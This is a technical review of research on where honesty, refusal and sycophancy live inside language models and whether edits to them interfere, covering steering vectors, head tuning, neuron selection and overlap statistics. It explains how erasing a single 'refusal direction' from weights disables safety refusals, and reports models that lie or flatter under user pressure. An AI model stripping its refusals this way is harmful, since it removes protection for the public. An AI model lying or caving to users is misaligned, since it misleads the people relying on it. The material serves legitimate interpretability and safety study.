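# Overlap and interference between the components behind honesty, refusal and sycophancy in language models

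## Honesty, refusal and sycophancy as behaviors inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn such a network into a chat assistant, companies train it further to give accurate answers, refuse dangerous requests and stick to a correct answer when the user objects. Researchers call the first two behaviors honesty and refusal. They study the third through the opposite fault, sycophancy, which means favoring the user's approval over independent judgment.

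Retraining the whole network can shift honesty, refusal or sycophancy, but much smaller changes also work. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* that about 4 percent of a model's attention heads (units that carry information between tokens) had a marked effect on sycophantic apologies. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) largely switched off refusal in 13 open chat models by erasing one direction from each model's internal activity. Changes like these are localized edits, which alter a small, chosen set of components (parts of the network that someone can edit separately) to change one behavior.

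Suppose a developer has three localized edits for the same model, one per behavior, and each has passed its own test. Those tests don't show whether all three can go into the product together, because each ran on a model without the other two edits. If the edits change the same parts of the model, or affect the same later computation, installing one may undo or exaggerate the effect of another.

### What the three words mean

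Refusal is the simplest of the three behaviors to define. Arditi and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The unedited model declined and offered to help with something else. This is called direct refusal because the prompt contains only the request. In pressure refusal, the model declines even though the prompt also urges it to comply. A model that does well on direct refusal can still do badly on pressure refusal.

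To test sycophancy, Chen and colleagues asked a model a question, replied to its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and later asked for a final answer. Llama-2-13B Chat, an older Meta model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92 percent of questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 81.11 percent.

Sycophancy includes more than giving in to a user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separate sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise. If a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees and calls the user brilliant, the reply counts as both. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) similarly distinguishes agreement, which is about whether the model adopts a position, from praise, which is about how highly the model rates the position or its author. Most of the excessive praise in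 that study was for users' contributions, and a model can give such praise without changing its position. So an edit that stops a model from abandoning correct answers might leave its excessive praise unchanged.

Honesty is the most troublesome of the three behaviors because most experiments on it measure truthfulness instead. *Truthful AI* (2021) made the distinction early, and *Representation Engineering* (2023) defines it precisely. A truthful model asserts only correct statements, whatever it believes, while an honest model asserts only what it believes, meaning what it represents as true, even if that is wrong. For example, a model is dishonest if it puts the US poverty rate in 2020 at 11.4 percent when the question is neutral, but writes 4 percent in a press release because the prompt makes the lower figure convenient. If it had answered 4 percent both times, it would have been wrong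 but still honest. Honesty also includes admitting ignorance, which a test of factual answers may not reward.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by making that comparison. It treats a model's consistent answer to neutral questions as its belief, then prompts the model with a reason to misstate the fact and counts a lie if its statement contradicts that belief. None of the 30 models tested, all available in early 2025, was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so using accuracy to measure honesty could reverse the trend.

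Researchers still measure truthfulness in place of honesty partly because it requires only an answer key. Measuring honesty requires some way to tell what the model assesses as true, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept "operationally undefined" when researchers lack one. Truthfulness can still provide some evidence about honesty. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a false belief. But that hypothesis doesn't cover TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, and Ren and colleagues complain that developers often treat such truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty.

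These definitions link the behaviors even without evidence about a model's internals. Vennemeyer and colleagues count sycophantic agreement only on questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so a sycophantic reply contradicts the model's own neutral answer. This nearly meets Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie, which also requires an intent to mislead. Refusal is linked to honesty through scoring. Ren and colleagues' benchmark does not count evasive replies as lies, so an edit that only made a model refuse more often could raise its honesty score. *Truthful AI* mentions the extreme case of a system that trivially satisfies the definitions by making no statements.

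The three behaviors can still diverge on an everyday prompt. Suppose a user writes, "I've read up on this and antibiotics kill the flu virus. How much of my dog's leftover amoxicillin should I take?" The premise is false, since antibiotics act on bacteria, and the request is risky. A model with only its refusal strengthened might decline without correcting the false belief. Reducing only its sycophancy might lead it to correct the user but still give a dose. An edit that made the model more forthcoming with what it represents as true could also make it more likely to give the dose. A good reply corrects the claim, withholds the dose and sends the user to a doctor, which requires honesty, refusal and low sycophancy together.

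### The parts an edit can reach

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token in the text, and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back:

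stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

Each layer first runs its attention heads in parallel. Each head copies information from the streams of other tokens into the current token's stream. If the user objected, for instance, a head could carry that fact to the token where the reply begins. The layer then runs its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which consists of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds one fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

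A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are computed anew for each prompt. An edit to the weights is saved in the model file, while an edit to activations needs extra code that intervenes as the model runs. The most common activation edit adds a steering vector, a fixed vector meant to strengthen or weaken a behavior.

A steering vector points along a direction in activation space, the space of all values that the stream could take. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by averaging activations on harmful prompts, averaging them on harmless prompts and subtracting. When they added it to the stream of Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the model declined to list the benefits of yoga and warned that the information could be dangerous. To erase the direction, they applied

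x′ = x − (x·r)r

to every activation x, where r is the refusal direction at length one and x·r is how far x extends along it. A permanent version exists as well. Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes W′ = W − r(rᵀW), after which no part of the network can write along r. Since the stream is only a sum of what the parts write, it never contains r, and the weight edit has exactly the same effect as the activation edit.

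The edit involves a single direction but changes the embedding matrices and the output matrices of every attention and MLP layer, so whether it is "small" depends on what is counted. Chen and colleagues changed a few dozen heads and froze everything else. Counting the components the two edits share is nearly meaningless, because the first edit slightly changes nearly all of them.

Another unit to edit is the feature, which is found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separately trained network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it represents one recognizable concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average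 token, and their weighted sum recovered at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss a fair amount of what the activations contain. The researchers found a feature for sycophantic praise, another for openness and honesty, and a general harm-related feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine.

Even when two behaviors have separate features, changing one feature can affect both behaviors. In one demonstration by Templeton and colleagues, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The ordinary model replied that the phrase was old and well known. With the praise feature fixed at five times its maximum, the model instead called the user a genius and accepted the saying as new. One example at such an extreme setting doesn't show how large the effect is at usable strengths, but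 the developer with three edits has to worry about this kind of side effect.

### Superposition

The usual reason to expect such side effects is that many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

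Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used tiny networks to show how a model could represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, and a network can use these to represent the extra features. Features then share neurons, which causes interference, so one feature switching on looks like several others switching on faintly. In the simplest case, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 90 percent sparsity, with each feature usually absent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring directions were 72 degrees apart, so a full-strength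 signal on one registered at about 0.31, the cosine of that angle, on the next.

Sparsity keeps interference between features tolerable, because two rare features are seldom active at the same time. A steering vector that acts on every token removes some of that protection, because its feature is always active.

Researchers now dispute whether real models store features this way in their neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples from image models. He estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a related model, which raised its prediction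 loss by only 2.9 percent, though they grant that some neurons mix unrelated roles. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased, and the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

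The components behind these behaviors could overlap even if each neuron has only one function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Similarly, a neuron that registered certainty in the user's tone could contribute to both refusal and sycophancy.

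The case for expecting interference is stronger in the residual stream than in individual neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that superposition occurs in the neurons but expects something like it in the stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, add that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through a stream with too few dimensions, which can link unrelated parts.

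### What "shared" can mean

When researchers report that two behaviors, such as refusal and sycophancy, share machinery, they may mean that the same attention head, neuron or weight was identified for both. Two edits, one for each behavior, then change some of the same weights, and the later edit can overwrite the earlier one.

Two behaviors can also share a direction without sharing any components. Suppose heads in layer 12 serve one behavior, neurons in layer 15 serve another, and both write along the same direction in the residual stream. Later layers receive only the sum, so the two outputs would add up or cancel even though a count of shared heads and neurons would be zero. Conversely, two heads in the same layer can write to separate subspaces and never interact, because each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

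The hardest overlap to spot is a shared decision, where separate components lead to the same later choice. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two such directions (1 for identical, 0 for perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any one of the directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

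Some of that similarity may be geometric, since a vector with a cosine of 0.5 to another has a component along it equal to half its own length. Geometry explains the erasure test by Joad and colleagues less easily. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond its abilities or premised on its being human. Those refusals were therefore produced by some other mechanism, though not a wholly separate one, because the study also found a core of SAE features common to the different kinds of refusal. For the developer, this means that two edits with no component in common, and nearly perpendicular directions, could still both change how readily the model refuses.

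The overlap between behaviors also depends on the layer. Agreeing with a user who is right can look the same in the output as agreeing with one who is wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for these two kinds of agreement were almost the same in layers 2 to 10 (cosine about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07), then partly realigned from layer 30. An edit in the early layers would probably change both kinds, while an edit near layer 25 has a fair chance of changing only the sycophantic kind.

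## Finding and tuning the few components behind one behavior

Researchers have to find the components behind each behavior before they can compare them. Most methods score many candidates for their influence on the behavior, then edit only the highest-scoring ones. Methods of this kind for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal each appeared in 2023 or 2024, and researchers still use all three as starting points.

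### Pinpoint tuning for sycophancy

The sycophancy method, supervised pinpoint tuning, begins with activation patching. This technique replaces a component's activation with one recorded in another run to test whether the component causes a behavior. Chen and colleagues used a variant called path patching. They ran a model on a prompt in which the user objects to its answer ("I don't think that is true, are you sure?") and on a nearly identical prompt in which the user agrees ("I do think that is true, are you sure?"). They then repeated the first run, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the second run and holding every other component's output fixed. This removes the objection's effect on that head's output.

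The model might open its reply with "Apologies" or with "Yes, I'm sure". If a and b are its scores for those two openings, then

F = a / (a + b)

measures how far it leans toward apologizing. A head's importance is the relative change in F after the swap, averaged over many pairs of prompts. In Llama-2-13B Chat, swapping one head in layer 31 lowered F by 5.1 percent, and swapping one in layer 16 lowered it by 3.8 percent.

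No single head had much effect, so the researchers replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads, one after another, with each head's average output over the agreeing prompts. The model's rate of apologizing fell from 100 percent to 18 percent, but its accuracy after a challenge rose only from 30 percent to a little over 40. This may be partly because these heads also have other functions. They gave 46 percent of their attention to the user's challenge, compared with 15 percent for other heads, but the remaining 54 percent went to the rest of the conversation.

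Chen and colleagues therefore trained the heads instead of deleting them. They picked the top 32 heads in models with 7 billion parameters, 64 in the 13-billion model and 192 in the 70-billion model, and froze everything else. The training conversations showed an assistant that keeps a right answer when challenged, but apologizes for a wrong one and corrects it. For comparison, they fine-tuned every weight on the same data. Each cell below gives percentages for the unedited model, full fine-tuning and pinpoint tuning, in that order.

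| Model | Heads trained | Right answers kept when challenged | Grade-school math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 21.2 / 80.0 / 80.3 | 24.7 / 14.6 / 23.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 64 | 18.9 / 84.1 / 86.7 | 33.9 / 25.3 / 35.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 192 | 23.7 / 86.1 / 91.3 | 49.5 / 45.3 / 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 63.6 / 78.5 / 84.7 | 42.6 / 32.5 / 43.8 |

Pinpoint tuning matched or beat full fine-tuning on sycophancy and did much less damage to math, but this doesn't show that the advantage came from which heads were trained. When Chen and colleagues trained 64 randomly chosen heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, it kept 74.1 percent of its right answers on average, an improvement about four-fifths as large as that from training the 64 best heads. Training the top 16 heads gave 69.0 percent and the top 32 gave 76.8 percent, so path patching mainly reduced the number of heads that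 needed training, rather than identifying the only ones that would work.

Preserving other skills doesn't require tuning only a few components either. LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to the weight matrices, kept 79.7 percent of right answers when applied across the whole network, and math accuracy rose to 37.9 percent.

Pinpoint tuning also barely affected another form of sycophancy. On survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the unedited 13-billion-parameter model matched the user's stated opinion 83.5 percent of the time. The rate was 81.3 percent after pinpoint tuning and 80.7 percent after full fine-tuning. The heads that produce an apology when a user challenges an answer may have little to do with mirroring opinions, or the training data may have been too narrow for the effect to extend to them.

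### A 2026 reimplementation

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) rebuilt pinpoint tuning as a baseline for their own method, which trains a model without an answer key by using the Bayesian Truth Serum as a reward. They tested SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face, on true/false questions with or without a user's mistaken opinion. They used path patching on 128 questions to rank the model's 576 attention heads, then trained LoRA adapters on the top 32.

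Before training, the researchers checked the ranking by setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero. The sycophantic fraction, which measures how strongly the model favors the user's answer over the correct one, was 0.43 with the chosen heads zeroed and 0.59 with 32 random heads zeroed. The chosen heads therefore matter more to sycophancy than random ones do. Both figures come from models with zeroed heads, so they don't measure how much the chosen heads contribute to sycophancy in the intact model.

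After training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 3 of 100 test questions, down from 24. Accuracy rose from 77 to 96 percent with the opinion present and from 97 to 99 percent without it. Mytsyk and colleagues also tested a prompt that additionally asked the model to estimate what percentage of people would answer "true". Under that prompt, the edited model was less accurate than the unedited one, scoring 61 percent versus 73 with the opinion present and 76 percent versus 91 without it. The opinion changed 19 percent of the edited model's answers, compared with 26.6 percent of the unedited model's, but this difference was not statistically significant.

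The edit against sycophancy lowered truthfulness by 15 points on questions where no user was applying pressure, and testing with only the training prompt would not have shown the drop. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,600 examples, with LoRA add-ons on all the heads, did not cause this problem. Accuracy under the changed prompt rose to 95 percent with the user's opinion in the prompt and 97 percent without it.

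Mytsyk and colleagues blame the combination of few heads and a single instruction format. That is plausible, but the pinpoint run also used twice the learning rate and trained fewer kinds of weight matrix, and they ran each method only once. The result is a good reason to test localized edits under several prompts, but weaker evidence that localization itself makes edits fragile.

### Inference-time intervention for truthfulness

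In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ranked heads by the information in their outputs, rather than by changing each head and measuring the effect, as path patching does. They paired TruthfulQA's 817 questions with true and false answers, giving 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, and recorded every head's output at the last token.

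For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the head's output whether the answer is true:

p(true) = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the head's output and θ is a direction that the probe learns. The sigmoid turns the result into a probability. Probes on many heads did no better than guessing, while the best, on a head in layer 14, classified 83.3 percent of held-out pairs correctly. Across the benchmark, probe accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's written answers. Li and colleagues concluded that the model can represent a correct answer internally and still write a false one.

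The edit itself involves no training of the model. For the K heads with the best probes, it adds a fixed vector to the head's output at every token the model generates:

x′ = x + ασθ

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is the number of standard deviations to shift them by. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the probe's direction with the vector from the average output for false answers to the average output for true answers. The intervention raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

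A large intervention strength α can make a model's answers less informative. A model can avoid falsehoods by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so Li and colleagues multiplied the truthfulness score by an informativeness score and tuned α to balance the two. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) applies a related intervention only to responses that seem to need it. In its tests on Llama-2-7B Chat, truthfulness kept rising and informativeness kept falling as the intervention covered more heads at greater strength. A strong truthfulness edit may therefore make a model decline more questions, in addition to any effect of a refusal edit.

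A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. The false answers in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions, so a probe could score well by detecting how familiar a claim is. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem with fitting a probe only on cases where the model answers truthfully. In those cases the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the probe may have learned to detect either one. Researchers have since used probes to choose heads for sycophancy as well, and the same caution applies there.

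Models may also represent truth along more than one direction. Li and colleagues found that a second probe, forced to be perpendicular to the first, still performed better than chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated directions that track truth in one domain from a direction that tracks it across domains, then steered Llama-8B along each. Most of the domain-specific directions helped the model favor correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction made it worse at this. The paper suggests that the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy. If so, the broadest "truth" direction may be the most likely to interfere with a sycophancy edit.

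The heads may largely keep their roles through further training. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) ranks "truthful heads" in Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and applies the ranking to LLaVA-1.5, a model built from Vicuna that also accepts images. If such transfer holds generally, a developer could locate the heads once and reuse the result, at least within one family of models.

### Constructing the refusal direction

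For refusal, researchers can look for a direction in the residual stream without picking out any attention heads. Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They measured activations at the few fixed formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the chat model's reply, because by then the model has processed the whole request. They took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at each of these token positions in every layer, which gave many candidate directions. To choose among them, they tested each candidate on 32 further instructions of each kind. A good candidate had to stop refusals of harmful requests when they erased it, cause refusals of harmless ones when they added it, and change the model's other behavior as little as possible.

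Averaging alone would have picked up any difference between the two sets of prompts, including topic and wording. The selection step ties the vector to refusal by testing what the model does when the vector changes. Li and colleagues instead chose their heads by probe accuracy and tested the effect on the model's answers only afterward.

The best location varies by model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, repeated the construction on three newer models and selected layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B.

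Researchers have also revised the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Joad and colleagues found 11 partly separate refusal directions. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) lists several other later accounts, including multiple directions that work independently, a single MLP neuron that is enough to control refusal, and a set of "safety neurons" making up about 5 percent of all neurons. These accounts could all be partly true if a model has several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal. Arditi and colleagues' method would then find one effective way to control refusal, which is all an edit needs, without finding everything that contributes to it.

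### Scoring weights by their gradients

Patching takes a separate run for each component, which is impractical for billions of weights. A score based on gradients takes less computation. Let B be a number that measures a behavior, such as how much more likely the model is to open with a refusal than with "Sure". The gradient g of B with respect to a weight w is the rate at which B changes as w changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every weight.

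Deleting a weight means moving it from w to 0, a change of −w. If B changes at a steady rate along the way, then

B(weight deleted) − B(weight kept) ≈ −w × g

so |w × g| estimates the size of the effect. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. A large weight scores near zero if the behavior doesn't respond to it. So does a weight that is already close to zero, since deleting it would change little.

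The approximation fails when B doesn't change at a steady rate with w. Suppose B equals w until w reaches 1, then stays at 1. At w = 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero too, yet deleting the weight would take B from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct effect of 1.

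Both versions still score weights one at a time. If either of two weights can sustain a refusal alone, deleting only one won't stop the refusal, so each can score low even though deleting both would stop it.

The same calculation works for activations, with another value in place of zero. Cheng and colleagues multiplied the difference between a component's steered and unsteered activations by the gradient averaged over ten steps between the two. This let them score all 195,865 connections they considered between components in Qwen 3 8B.

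### How repeatable localization is

A list of "refusal components" reflects the method as much as the model if another equally reasonable method would have picked different components. Two 2026 studies tested whether the choice of method changes which refusal components are picked, and their results look contradictory.

Cheng and colleagues made refusal steering vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways: taking the difference between means, training a vector to make the model predict the desired responses, and training a vector on pairs of contrasting responses. The vectors were not very similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. The researchers then used gradient scores to find each vector's circuit, the set of connections that carries its effect through the later layers. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the effect.

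Although the vectors differed, their circuits were nearly the same. Roughly 90 percent or more of the smaller circuit in any pair also appeared in the larger one. None of the circuits compared covered more than about 15 percent of the connections, so random sets of connections of the same size would have shared about 15 percent at most. A circuit found with the first kind of vector also carried most of the effect of the other kinds, while random circuits twice as large carried less than 10 percent.

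Cheng and colleagues also used gradient scores to choose which entries of the vectors to set to zero. They could zero about 85 percent of the entries in Gemma, 88 percent in Qwen and 96 percent in Llama while keeping most of the effect. One Llama vector still worked with 9 of its 3,072 entries, and its attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts the model answers) fell by only about 5 percent on one benchmark. Careful selection matters mainly when this many entries are dropped. Dropping entries at random did little harm up to about 40 percent, and dropping the smallest ones worked up to about 80 percent.

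Eswar and colleagues compared seven methods of selecting the components behind the same behavior. Each component was a row of a weight matrix, which produces one number in a layer's output, and their edit set whole rows to zero. Four of the methods were simple: random choice, the size of the weights, the average size of a row's output, and Wanda, which combines weights with the size of their inputs. The other three trace the model's output back to its parts: integrated gradients; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backward one layer at a time; and a consensus of the two.

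Their general test removed the 30 percent of rows that a selector ranked least important, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. They also checked whether each selector gave the same ranking from 8 text samples as from 128. These are the results for five of the selectors on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 samples | Perplexity after removal |
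|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average output size | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most repeatable selectors were by far the worst. They ranked the rows almost the same way every time, but removing the lowest-ranked rows severely damaged the model. Finding the same components with a second batch of prompts is therefore no evidence that they are the right ones.

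For refusal, Eswar and colleagues compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones and looked for rows that push the model to comply specifically with the harmful ones. They lowered the scores of rows that matter for ordinary text, then zeroed the highest-scoring rows. On Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows chosen by the three tracing methods raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82 and 95 percent, while the model refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless prompts. Choosing rows by average output size instead cut refusals of hateful requests from 48.8 to 12.4 percent.

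A control showed that the effect depended on which rows were zeroed, not only on which layers they were in. The model refused 92.6 percent of crime requests after zeroing the rows LRP selected, compared with an average of 26.4 percent after zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer.

On a harder set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the edits raised refusals from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. The hate and crime edits also lowered math accuracy by 22 to 34 points. Pinpoint tuning hardly affected math, so deleting rows looks like a less precise way to change behavior, even when the selector works.

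The rows selected by LRP and those selected by integrated gradients were each sufficient to install refusal, but the two methods mostly selected different rows. In every model and harm category, only 3 to 6 percent of the rows that appeared in at least one top-1-percent list appeared in both. If the lists are equally long, they shared about 6 to 11 percent of their rows, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can each produce it.

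This is compatible with the 90 percent overlap between circuits, because the two studies varied different things. Cheng and colleagues used one scoring method on three vectors added at the same layer, and counted connections between whole heads and MLPs. Eswar and colleagues used different scoring methods and counted single rows. Two methods could therefore agree that an MLP matters for refusal and still choose different rows inside it.

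Redundancy could help a developer combine edits. If many sets of rows can install refusal, some of them may avoid the heads that a sycophancy edit needs, although neither study tried this. Redundancy also makes a low overlap between two behaviors hard to interpret. LRP and integrated gradients select rows that overlap by only about 10 percent even when both are used to find refusal rows. If LRP were used for refusal and integrated gradients for sycophancy, a 10 percent overlap would therefore not show that the two behaviors are nearly independent.

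## Measuring overlap and interference

A 10 percent overlap between the components found for two behaviors could be a lot or a little, depending on how much two random sets of components would overlap and how much the results of two searches for the same behavior would. Even a high overlap doesn't show that editing one behavior changes the other, so researchers have to make the edits and measure both behaviors.

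### Comparing sets and rankings

Suppose a method has picked 32 attention heads for refusal and 32 for sycophancy. The simplest measure is the intersection size, the number of heads in both sets. The Jaccard index divides it by the number of heads in at least one set:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. When two sets of equal size partly overlap, the index is lower than the fraction of each set that is shared. For example, two sets of 32 heads with 16 in common share half their heads but score 16/48, or 0.33.

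Both measures treat a head as either in or out, so the most important head counts the same as one that barely made the list. The measured overlap also depends on the length of the list. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared the connections that small open base models and their instruction-tuned versions use to choose between a false statement in the prompt and a fact learned in training. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the Jaccard index was 0.67 for the top 10 connections, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000. They had decided in advance to count anything above 0.6 as high, so whether this model's overlap counted as high depended on how many connections they compared.

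Tied scores can distort the result even more. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in logical proofs. They compared the top 10 heads of an ordinary model with those of a version with 75 percent of its weights held at zero, and the Jaccard index was 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the selection rule took tied heads in numerical order in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.03.

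Spearman correlation avoids the cut-off by comparing the full rankings of all N heads. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a head's two ranks. Its weakness is that most heads matter little to either behavior, and they dominate the sum. If two behaviors had the same top 32 heads in a model with 576, but the other 544 were in random order, ρ would be only about 0.16.

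The sign of the scores matters too. Pandere and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 between base and tuned models when they ranked heads by absolute score, but 0.65 to 0.84 when they kept the signs. A head that promotes refusal and suppresses sycophancy would rank high for both behaviors by absolute score. A developer would want to know the signs, because strengthening that head would increase refusal and reduce sycophancy.

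### Comparing directions and subspaces

For two directions u and v, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Two steering vectors reinforce each other if their cosine is 0.8 and partly cancel if it is −0.8. The cosine does not depend on their lengths, however. A vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 to the refusal direction moves the activations 2 units along that direction, more than twice as far as a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9.

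A behavior may also take up several directions, which together span a subspace. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, compare two subspaces through their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For two subspaces of k dimensions each, the overlap is the mean squared cosine of these angles:

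overlap = (1/k) Σ cos²θᵢ = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

The columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and the columns of V do the same for the second. The last expression is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, divided by k, so computing the overlap doesn't require finding the angles.

A floor and a wall are planes that share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. Their overlap, the average of the squared cosines of those angles, is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. In four dimensions, two planes can have both angles at 45 degrees, which also gives 0.5. An edit could avoid the one direction that the floor and wall share. The planes in the second pair share no direction, but every direction in one is at 45 degrees to the other. The average is the same in both cases, and squaring the cosines removes the sign that would show whether two edits reinforce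 or cancel each other.

The result also depends on how researchers build the subspace. For each matched pair of prompts, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the activations on the prompt meant to suppress a behavior from those on the prompt meant to produce it. They then subtracted the average difference and took the two directions along which the remaining differences varied most, so the subspace describes variation around that average. Arditi and colleagues used the average difference itself as their refusal direction, so the two methods could produce nearly perpendicular directions.

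### What chance alone would produce

Mytsyk and colleagues picked 32 of 576 heads for sycophancy. If someone picked 32 heads at random for a second behavior, each would have a 32/576 chance of being in the first set, so the expected number of shared heads is

32 × 32 / 576 ≈ 1.8

The exact chance of sharing x heads comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For two sets of n heads out of N,

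P(x shared) = C(n, x) × C(N − n, n − x) / C(N, n)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. Here the standard deviation is about 1.3. Two random sets share at least two heads 54 percent of the time, so finding two shared heads means nothing. They share six or more only 0.6 percent of the time.

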